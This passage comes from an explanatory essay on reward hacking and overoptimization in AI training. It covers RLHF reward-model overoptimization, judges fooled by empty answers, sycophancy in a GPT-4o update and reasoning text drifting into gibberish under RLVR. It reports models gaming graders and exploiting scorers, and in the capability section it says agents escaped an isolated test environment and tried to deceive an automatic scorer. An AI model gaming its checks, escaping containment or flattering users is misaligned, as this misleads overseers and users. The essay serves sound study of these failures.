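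In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could likewise start out rarer and still dominate by the end if training was diverse enough. The boundary beyond which it dominated was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting frequency against diversity, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency required multiplying diversity by about the same factor each time.

There is less evidence from full-scale training. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't contradict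 each other, but it's unclear how general the effect is.

Penalising the cheats a monitor detects can backfire, because the undetected ones keep their high reward and become a larger share of what remains. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, instead direct what the model learns from detected cheats into a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented cheats that the monitors had missed, and the models still learned the task.

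### Whether stronger searchers cheat more neatly

Even weak searchers can produce orderly cheating rather than gibberish when a simulator constrains their output. Sims's creatures and the CoastRunners boat came from searches that, unlike coding agents, had no general knowledge, yet their behaviour was easy to follow because the simulators gave it order. Whatever an agent does at the controls, the boat moves through water, and a tower of blocks falls according to the simulated gravity. The search for fooling images had no such constraint, since it could put any colour at any point, and it produced gibberish.

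For code and text, the constraint has to come from whatever proposes the changes, as it seems to have done in GEPA's readable prompts. More capable language models have generally learned more about how people write, so their output tends to be more orderly, but this doesn't show that planning ability is the cause. A weak model trained on good prose would probably also exploit the score in grammatical sentences.

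Capability more clearly affects which exploits an agent can find. A blind search would be unlikely to discover how to edit a chess file, because completing only half of the necessary commands earns no partial credit. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hu and colleagues report that cheats have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved. NIST, the American standards agency, expects a growing threat to evaluations if that continues.

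More capable models don't consistently cheat more or less. In the chess test, the newer model hacked more often, but AISI found no clear trend and thinks training methods matter a great deal. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the strongest OpenAI model cheated least of all. A model that can find more exploits may also have been better trained not to use them.

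None of these comparisons varies only the strength of the searcher. A fair experiment would give weak and strong models the same starting program and the same faulty checker, then ask people to judge whether the winning programs made sense without telling them which model produced each one. Reporting may also be biased towards exploits that make good stories, such as a boat going in circles. Tangled code that passes a test for reasons nobody can work out is easy to dismiss as an ordinary bug.

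## Text tuned to a learned reward model

A program can check whether another program sorts a list correctly, but it can't directly check whether a summary is good. Developers of language models therefore train a second model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn text predictors into usable chatbots. But the learned score contains errors, and strong enough optimization will find outputs that score higher than they should. Researchers can control the amount of optimization, so they have plotted output quality against it to see where quality starts to fall.

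### From comparisons to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to Reddit posts. The researchers first trained language models to imitate the summaries people wrote of their own posts. Paid labelers then read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons.

A reward model reads a post and a summary and returns a single number, *r*. The difference between two summaries' numbers gives the predicted chance that people prefer summary A to summary B:

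P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to write summaries that score highly. The reward also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

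*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ × log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is the post, *y* is the summary, π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and tuned models write that summary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.05, a summary that tuning has made 1,000 times as likely loses 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35 points. The average of ln(π/π₀) over the tuned model's outputs is the KL divergence between the two models. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

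Moderate tuning worked well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of the gain, but correcting for length lowered the preference for them by only about 5 points.

### What heavy tuning did to the summaries

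Stiennon and colleagues then tuned a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, some lightly and some very heavily, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light tuning improved the summaries. With heavier tuning, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell.

For a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the heavily tuned model wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued with a row of question marks and a crude demand for a change of policy. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed the same template, and several ended with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still give the rough gist of the posts.

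The model that wrote these summaries had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. Over a 48-token summary, that means each token was typically about 180 times as likely as under the original model.

Flaws found in tests of the reward models may explain some of these habits. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The smaller model usually gave a summary of an embarrassing story a higher score if someone added "What should I do?" to the end, although the story contained no request for advice. The pleas for help in the overoptimized summaries look like an exaggerated form of the same flaw. But the researchers did not test that link, and the model behind those summaries was an earlier version.

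### Where the curves turn down

Plotting the decline properly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a model. This fixed "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, defined true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

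They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler search, best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Its KL divergence depends only on *n*:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This gives about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold scores followed two curves:

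best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when *d* = α/(2β). It returns to zero at *d* = α/β, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the gold score peaks at β × e^(α/β − 1) when *d* = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at *d* = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance.

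Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*. The gain then peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. It falls back to zero at *d* = 5, which takes around 200 billion samples, too many to generate in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

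At any given divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but their gold score was not measurably better. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far a model moves but doesn't improve the text it produces at a given divergence.

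Their sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrate overoptimization in best-of-*n*. The best of 10 by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was higher than the sponge's (0.90 versus 0.23), but its gold score was lower (−0.34 versus 0.48). The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for a single question are noisy, and the gold model is evidently fallible too.

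Even the answers that miss the point of the riddle are in ordinary English. Best-of-*n* only picks from what the original model writes, so it can make a given text at most *n* times as likely. Gibberish that the original model would produce once in a trillion answers stays very rare even with *n* = 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so small changes can accumulate until the model regularly writes text it would almost never have written at the start.

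Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and asked how much the amount of comparison data matters. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* passes log *M*, moving further from the original model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log *M* and raises its square root by about 40%.

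Aouad and colleagues' measurements with 600 to 300,000 comparisons agreed well with the square root of log *M*, although log *M* itself fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxies. Their experiments used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of existing samples, and they have not yet tested the rule on models trained by reinforcement learning.

### How much of a high score is error

Part of the gap between score and quality appears even when the reward model has no systematic bias. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, each following a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 answers averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6.

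Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the winning score. The winner's quality is therefore about 2.3. A perfect judge would have found an answer with a quality of 3.24. In general, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the standard deviation of the error rises to 2, the winning score goes up to about 7.2, but the winning answer's quality drops to about 1.4.

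Errors of this kind make the score overstate the gain, but they don't make more searching harmful. With a million answers instead of 1,000, the quality of the selected answer rises from 2.3 to about 3.4. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline in their gold scores must have another cause. They attribute the proxy's failure mainly to answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

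The result also changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. If quality is distributed as before but the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1, the best score out of 1,000 is typically around 38, and the winner's average quality is below 0.1. An error of 38 or more occurs about once in 1,400 answers, while a quality of even 6 occurs about once in a billion. Almost every very high score therefore comes from an ordinary answer with a huge error.

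*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

They also prove that a KL penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. In the example above, an error of a million or more occurs once in a trillion answers. Suppose tuning raises that to one in 100,000. The average reward rises by at least 10, entirely because of error. But the KL divergence is less than 0.0002, because the other 99,999 answers haven't changed, so the penalty is very small.

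A user of that model would notice almost no change, because nearly every answer would be as good as before. The catastrophe in the paper's title is the loss of all improvement, not a descent into nonsense. Error that is independent of quality can't lower the average quality of the selected answers below its starting value, however heavy the error's tail. If summaries get worse on average than the original model's, the error must be correlated with features that make a summary bad.

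Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with extreme rewards. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. They acknowledge that their independence assumption probably fails, and expect that future reward models could have heavier tails.

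### Small flaws that training multiplied

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, show that when a reward model wrongly favours a feature, a generator tuned against it can produce that feature in most of its outputs. They trained a reward model to recognise valid Sudoku grids from a million examples. The examples included 500 invalid grids deliberately labelled as valid, and only these ended in 7. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on test grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. A generator tuned against it soon ended about 85% of its grids with 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate valid grids produced valid ones 74.7% of the time.

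The same thing happened without planted errors in Chinese-to-English translation. Experts had marked the mistakes in a set of translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses happened to be in error-free passages. A system trained with a KL penalty and rewarded for error-free words learned to put ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run with a KL penalty, the favoured word was "conduct", and the system wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence".

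Other failures involved kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data. BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, was trained on human ratings that covered almost no repetitive translations. For long passages, it scored very repetitive translations at 42.7 on average and less repetitive ones at 42.3. As training raised the translation model's BLEURT score, its translations became more repetitive, even with a strong KL penalty.

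When a summarizer was rewarded for saying nothing that its source articles didn't support, more than 90% of its summaries shrank to one or two tokens, although the shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven. A nearly empty summary contains no false statements, much as the empty list in GenProg's sorting test contained nothing out of order.

Pang and colleagues used small specialised models, which had less knowledge of language than current chatbots to keep their output coherent. Their experiments still show that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary examples is poor evidence that a search can safely optimize against it. The planted Sudokus made up only 0.05% of the data, but after training, their flaw was the most common feature of the output.

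### Judges that accept empty answers

Many developers now use a general language model to judge answers instead of a specially trained reward model. For a mathematics problem, the judge is given the question, a reference solution and the new answer, and checks whether the answer agrees with the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was marking them correct.

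They then gave ten such empty answers to a range of judges. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted two of these answers on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | A blank space | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Asking judges to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgements, didn't reliably help, but retraining the judges did. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each down to its opening sentence, labelled the results wrong and added them to the judges' training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, none of which were in the added data, and agreed with human graders as well as before.

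A flaw in the judge leads to bad output only if the model being trained produces answers that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a flaw's exposure as the rate at which the starting model produces such answers times the rate at which the judge accepts them. With 256 answers per training step, answers that exploit a flaw are rewarded about 3 times per step if they make up 2% of the total and the judge accepts 60% of them, compared with about 2.3 times if they make up 1% and the judge accepts 90%.

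The experiment used a small language model and 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. Exposure did not predict what happened later, because a flaw that the judge accepted more often sometimes displaced the first one.

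All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and an accepted trick earns a larger share of the reward.

Lyu and colleagues saw these effects only after planting the flaws. Without planting, the starting model produced one of the 14 kinds in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and it exploited nothing within 300 steps in later runs. Judges have also improved. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 test strings.

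### From gibberish to flattery

The exposure rule suggests why overoptimization now tends to produce answers that are fluent but flawed. A current chatbot almost never writes gibberish, so even a judge that would accept gibberish has little chance to reward it. But the chatbot constantly writes answers that are slightly longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted than others, and a small bias towards any of these traits can be reinforced thousands of times. Lyu and colleagues tested only trivial answers, so extending their rule to style is a conjecture.

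Labelers' own preferences are another likely reason. If labelers enjoy flattery, an accurate reward model will learn to reward it, and more comparisons from the same people won't help. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold-model experiments leave this problem out because they treat the labels as the truth.

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal. This is the company's own diagnosis, but it fits the pattern of optimizing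 for approval at the expense of usefulness.

Later that year, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for that personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words.

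The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, even though the reward never applied to them. OpenAI thinks rewarded answers containing "goblin" went into later training data, which made the model even more likely to use the word. The word may have begun as a hitchhiker on the playful writing that the reward was meant to encourage, but once the reward itself favoured creature words, using them was metric exploitation. Each use of "goblin" made sense in its sentence, so the problem was visible only across many answers.

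Errors caused by length have proved hard to remove. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality, the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may still accept wrong answers because the answers are very long.

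Some of the annoying habits of chat models have causes other than too much optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls that Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and that people blamed "too much RLHF". He thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate, because developers' guidelines for the training data and the settings in which they deployed the model also shaped such refusals.

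Nobody appears to have counted how often overoptimization produces gibberish rather than flattery, and the public record probably overrepresents flattery. A developer will notice a model that writes "pls halp" long before release, but flattery can pass every check and reach millions of people. The 2025 run that collapsed into "Thought process:" became public only because the researchers chose to investigate it.

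## Reasoning text that drifts when only the answer is rewarded

When every training problem has a known answer, a short program can check the model's answers, so developers don't need a judge that might accept "Thought process:" as a solution. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is the main method for training models to reason. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and then a final answer. This check is hard to game, but it covers only the final answer, so nearly all of the text goes untested.

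In some models, the reasoning text has started to switch between languages, use ordinary words with private meanings, or repeat "illusions" over and over before a clear answer. This resembles what happened to the untested letters in the decaying sentence, except that those letters did nothing, while a model may need its reasoning to reach the answer.

### What the reward covers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying RLVR directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because it thought human ways of reasoning might limit the model. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning between two tags. The reward didn't depend on what the model wrote between the tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics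 competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. Each output then received an "advantage", a number for how well it did compared with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the output's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step in the solution or is a stray word beside it. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the right outputs and pushes down that of every token in the wrong ones.

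The reward can still protect the wording indirectly, because a model that needs its written reasoning will get answers wrong if that reasoning is garbled. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this protection varies by task. It measured whether the reasoning influenced the answer and whether the answer could be verified from the reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended up low, the average difference between models trained to answer immediately and models trained to reason first was about 5 percentage points, so garbled reasoning would have lowered scores only slightly. On tasks where either measure was high, the difference was 18 points.

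R1-Zero's training also included a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but with a weight of only 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps during the 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift but did not limit how far it could go.

Much of the change left the text readable. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common during training, and "wait" went from nearly absent to frequent. Training did not reward these words directly, but checking one's work is a sensible way to get more answers right.

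### Mixed languages, odd words and gibberish

DeepSeek also found that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It blamed the base model's training on both languages. For R1, the version it meant people to use, it began with several thousand readable examples and added a language-consistency reward:

(words in the target language) / (all words)

An output with 90% of its words in the right language earns 0.1 less than one with no mixing. The advantage formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so if all 16 answers are right and their rewards differ only because of language, even this small difference can produce advantages as large as those for accuracy.

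DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. This result comes from one small model, and scores fell on only one of two benchmarks, yet people often cite it as evidence that making reasoning readable lowers performance. Mixing languages is also a mild kind of disorder. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) points out that bilingual people do it too.

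According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1's starting examples included reasoning from R1-Zero that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. R1 is therefore not evidence of what happens when developers leave the reasoning text alone.

OpenAI's o3 produced much stranger text. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage containing "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another passage, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, and then continues the task. In o3's reasoning on science questions, "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often as in ordinary human text. The evaluation group METR found similar passages in GPT-5, including "Ear illusions" shortly before a note about the final steps of some code.

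While Meta was training CWM, a language model for programming, the model sometimes produced gibberish. *CWM* (2025) reports that gibberish usually earns lower rewards, so it becomes rarer at first. It can increase later, when some outputs that contain gibberish happen to succeed and training reinforces them. This was a particular problem in software engineering tasks, where the model worked through many rounds of commands and edits.

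To stop this reinforcement, Meta added a filter that rejected any output containing a token that was both rare in the vocabulary and had less than about a one in 950,000 chance of appearing where it did. The filter kept outputs with gibberish from being reinforced but did not mark the gibberish as wrong, and this was enough to stop the increase.

### How useless words get the credit

Meta's observation fits hitchhiking, which the shared advantage makes easy. Suppose a meaningless phrase appears in 4 of 16 outputs, and 8 of the 16 are right. If 3 of the 4 happen to be right, the phrase appears in 3 of the 8 successes, and basing the next round on those successes would raise its share from 25% to 37.5%. If only 1 of the 4 were right, its share would fall to 12.5%.

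If the phrase has no connection with success, such gains and losses cancel out on average and its frequency drifts. But 1a3orn describes how a connection could form. A model might reason well, happen to start repeating a word, and then get the answer right. Training reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition, so the next stretch of good reasoning is a little more likely to end in the same repetition. The repeated word then tends to accompany success and spreads further, even if it doesn't help the model reach the answer.

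Long tasks give reasoning text more opportunity to drift. In CWM's software engineering tasks, a single final reward covered up to 128 turns and about 131,000 tokens, so gibberish could be a tiny part of a successful output. This may be why the problem was worse in those tasks.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the Price equation on a toy policy, which followed it closely, and on two small language models. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, five of the nine models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less, none did. The equation accounted for the changes well,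 but the paper calls the habit a hitchhiker, which is debatable because following a suggestion that is usually right earns rewards.

The other experiment tracked 15 patterns in the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B as it trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Patterns that initially went with correct answers generally strengthened, and those that went with wrong answers weakened. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. However, the equation explains each change only after the model has been updated and can't forecast a whole training run.

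Neither experiment looked at odd words. They do suggest that hitchhiking, unlike reward hacking, would survive a perfect checker.

### Three theorems about language drift

Language drift is a move towards wording that is nonstandard, ungrammatical or, at the extreme, unreadable. For a mild example, Sullivan and Koller cite the style of Anthropic's Claude models, in which "only owners can merge" becomes "Merge is owner-gated". To prove general results, they define the drift of a model π as

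LD(π) = average over prompts *x* of KL(*P*(·|*x*) ‖ π(·|*x*))

where *P*(·|*x*) gives the probabilities of everything people might write in response to the prompt, both reasoning and answer, and π(·|*x*) gives the model's probabilities for the same texts. Nobody can calculate *P*, but the proofs need only assume that it exists and gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

Under this definition, drift rises when a model stops writing things that people write. Suppose people explain a problem in one of two clear ways, each half the time, and a model uses the second way only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 6.2, and would be infinite if it never used the second way, even though every explanation it writes is clear. A model that writes gibberish will also have high drift, so high drift alone doesn't show that a model is writing gibberish.

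The theorems compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example texts. Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any sequence of versions of a model in which the expected reward never falls. Their first theorem is that drift in such a run has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the best answer. Mixing it with the starting model, and raising its share from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, never lowers the expected reward, because its answers are as good as any model's. But the probability of human-like reasoning shrinks towards zero, and drift grows without limit.

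The theorem shows that the reward permits unlimited drift, but it gives no reason to expect drift, because it leaves out how training moves from one version to the next. The decaying sentence, by contrast, had a copying process that introduced errors at a known rate. Sullivan and Koller make the same distinction and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

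Their second theorem is that drift under SFT has a limit. In an SFT run, the model never becomes worse at predicting the example texts, as measured by cross-entropy. A text that makes up 1% of the examples contributes −0.01 × ln *q* to that measure, where *q* is the model's probability of writing it. As *q* approaches zero, the contribution grows without limit, so *q* must stay above some minimum greater than zero. The limit depends on the examples, and may allow a lot of drift if they are odd themselves.

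The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, there is a higher cap that allows a higher reward. The best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, so every other answer has a probability of zero. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within a given cap raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, because otherwise the capped model would not have been the best within it.

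Sullivan and Koller conclude that progress on the hardest problems will require accepting more and more language drift, but changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model copies their reasoning word for word but gives a wrong answer only once in a million attempts. The definition counts this lower error rate as a departure from human language, so the model's drift is about 1.06. If it errs once in a billion attempts, its drift is about 1.75, and the figure keeps rising as errors become rarer.

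Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. On a problem that most people get wrong, a model that kept the usual human reasoning but gave the right answer would write bad arguments followed by good answers. They argue that its words would no longer mean what they used to. However, the model could instead write the clear, correct solution that only a few people find. The proof allows the ideal model to write any reasoning, including a textbook solution, so it does not show that readable reasoning lowers reward. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

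### An experiment on three small models

Their experiment instead tested the idea that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new. If the base model can already solve a problem, RLVR only needs to make it use its existing method more often. If it can't, training has to reinforce new behaviour and may reinforce new ways of writing too.

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models on GSM8K, with five RLVR runs and five SFT runs for each. The SFT models imitated worked solutions. To measure legibility, the researchers cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer from each truncated chain without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the chain, whether or not that answer was right.

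| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility gap, best versions | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The legibility gap is the area between the RLVR and SFT curves, and a negative value means the RLVR text was harder to follow. The last column compares versions with similar accuracy, so the lower accuracy of the RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma doesn't fully explain their gap.

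Before training, the models kept inventing and answering new questions after the one they were given, and the researchers marked only the last answer. In 41% of cases, Qwen's first answer was right but a later, wrong one replaced it, so most of its improvement could come from learning to stop. This happened in only 6% of cases for Llama and 2% for Gemma. Those two models had more to learn, and their text, unlike Qwen's, became harder to follow.

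This pattern agrees with the hypothesis, but it comes from comparing only two models with one. Qwen also differs from the others in its training data and is much better at mathematics. And because the gap is measured between RLVR and SFT, not between RLVR and the untrained model, some of it may come from SFT teaching the models to write tidy solutions.

The drift in the paper's examples was mild. One RLVR-trained Llama model wrote that Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". Another confused the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog. The English is clumsy and some of the arithmetic is wrong, but Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the text is far more legible than the illegible passages in larger models.

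They also tested whether the models used their written reasoning by replacing a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem. The probability of the original answer dropped by about 0.6 for the RLVR versions of Llama and about 0.9 for those of Qwen.

Finally, they had models from different runs read each other's reasoning. The RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma understood each other less well than the SFT versions did, which Sullivan and Koller take as a sign that each run drifted in its own direction. But the SFT models had an advantage because they had all imitated the same solutions.

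### How often R1 writes gibberish

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure illegible reasoning in large models, but there was a problem with how Jose obtained the text. Jose examined 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before returning to a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and in larger models of the same type. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a set level of illegibility, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models were using text that people couldn't read.

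GPT-4o scored each chain of thought, giving higher numbers to less legible text. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options, and had a mean score of 4.30. R1-Zero's mean was 4.59. The small difference is surprising because DeepSeek had put effort into making R1 easier to read.

Jose had accessed R1 through a service that passes requests to outside hosting companies, and all the R1 requests went to a host called Targon. In 2026, a rerun with the same code but a different host, Novita, gave R1 a mean score of 2.28. About a fifth of the outputs from Targon had scored 7 or more, while none from Novita scored above 5. Even the worst Novita outputs were understandable.

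R1 also answered more accurately in the rerun, where the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. On questions where the original reasoning had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, R1 should have done better on the host where it produced more of it. A fault in how Targon ran the model is a more likely explanation, although nobody has identified one. Both hosts appear to have used compressed versions of R1 with the same numerical precision, and DeepSeek no longer offers the original for comparison.

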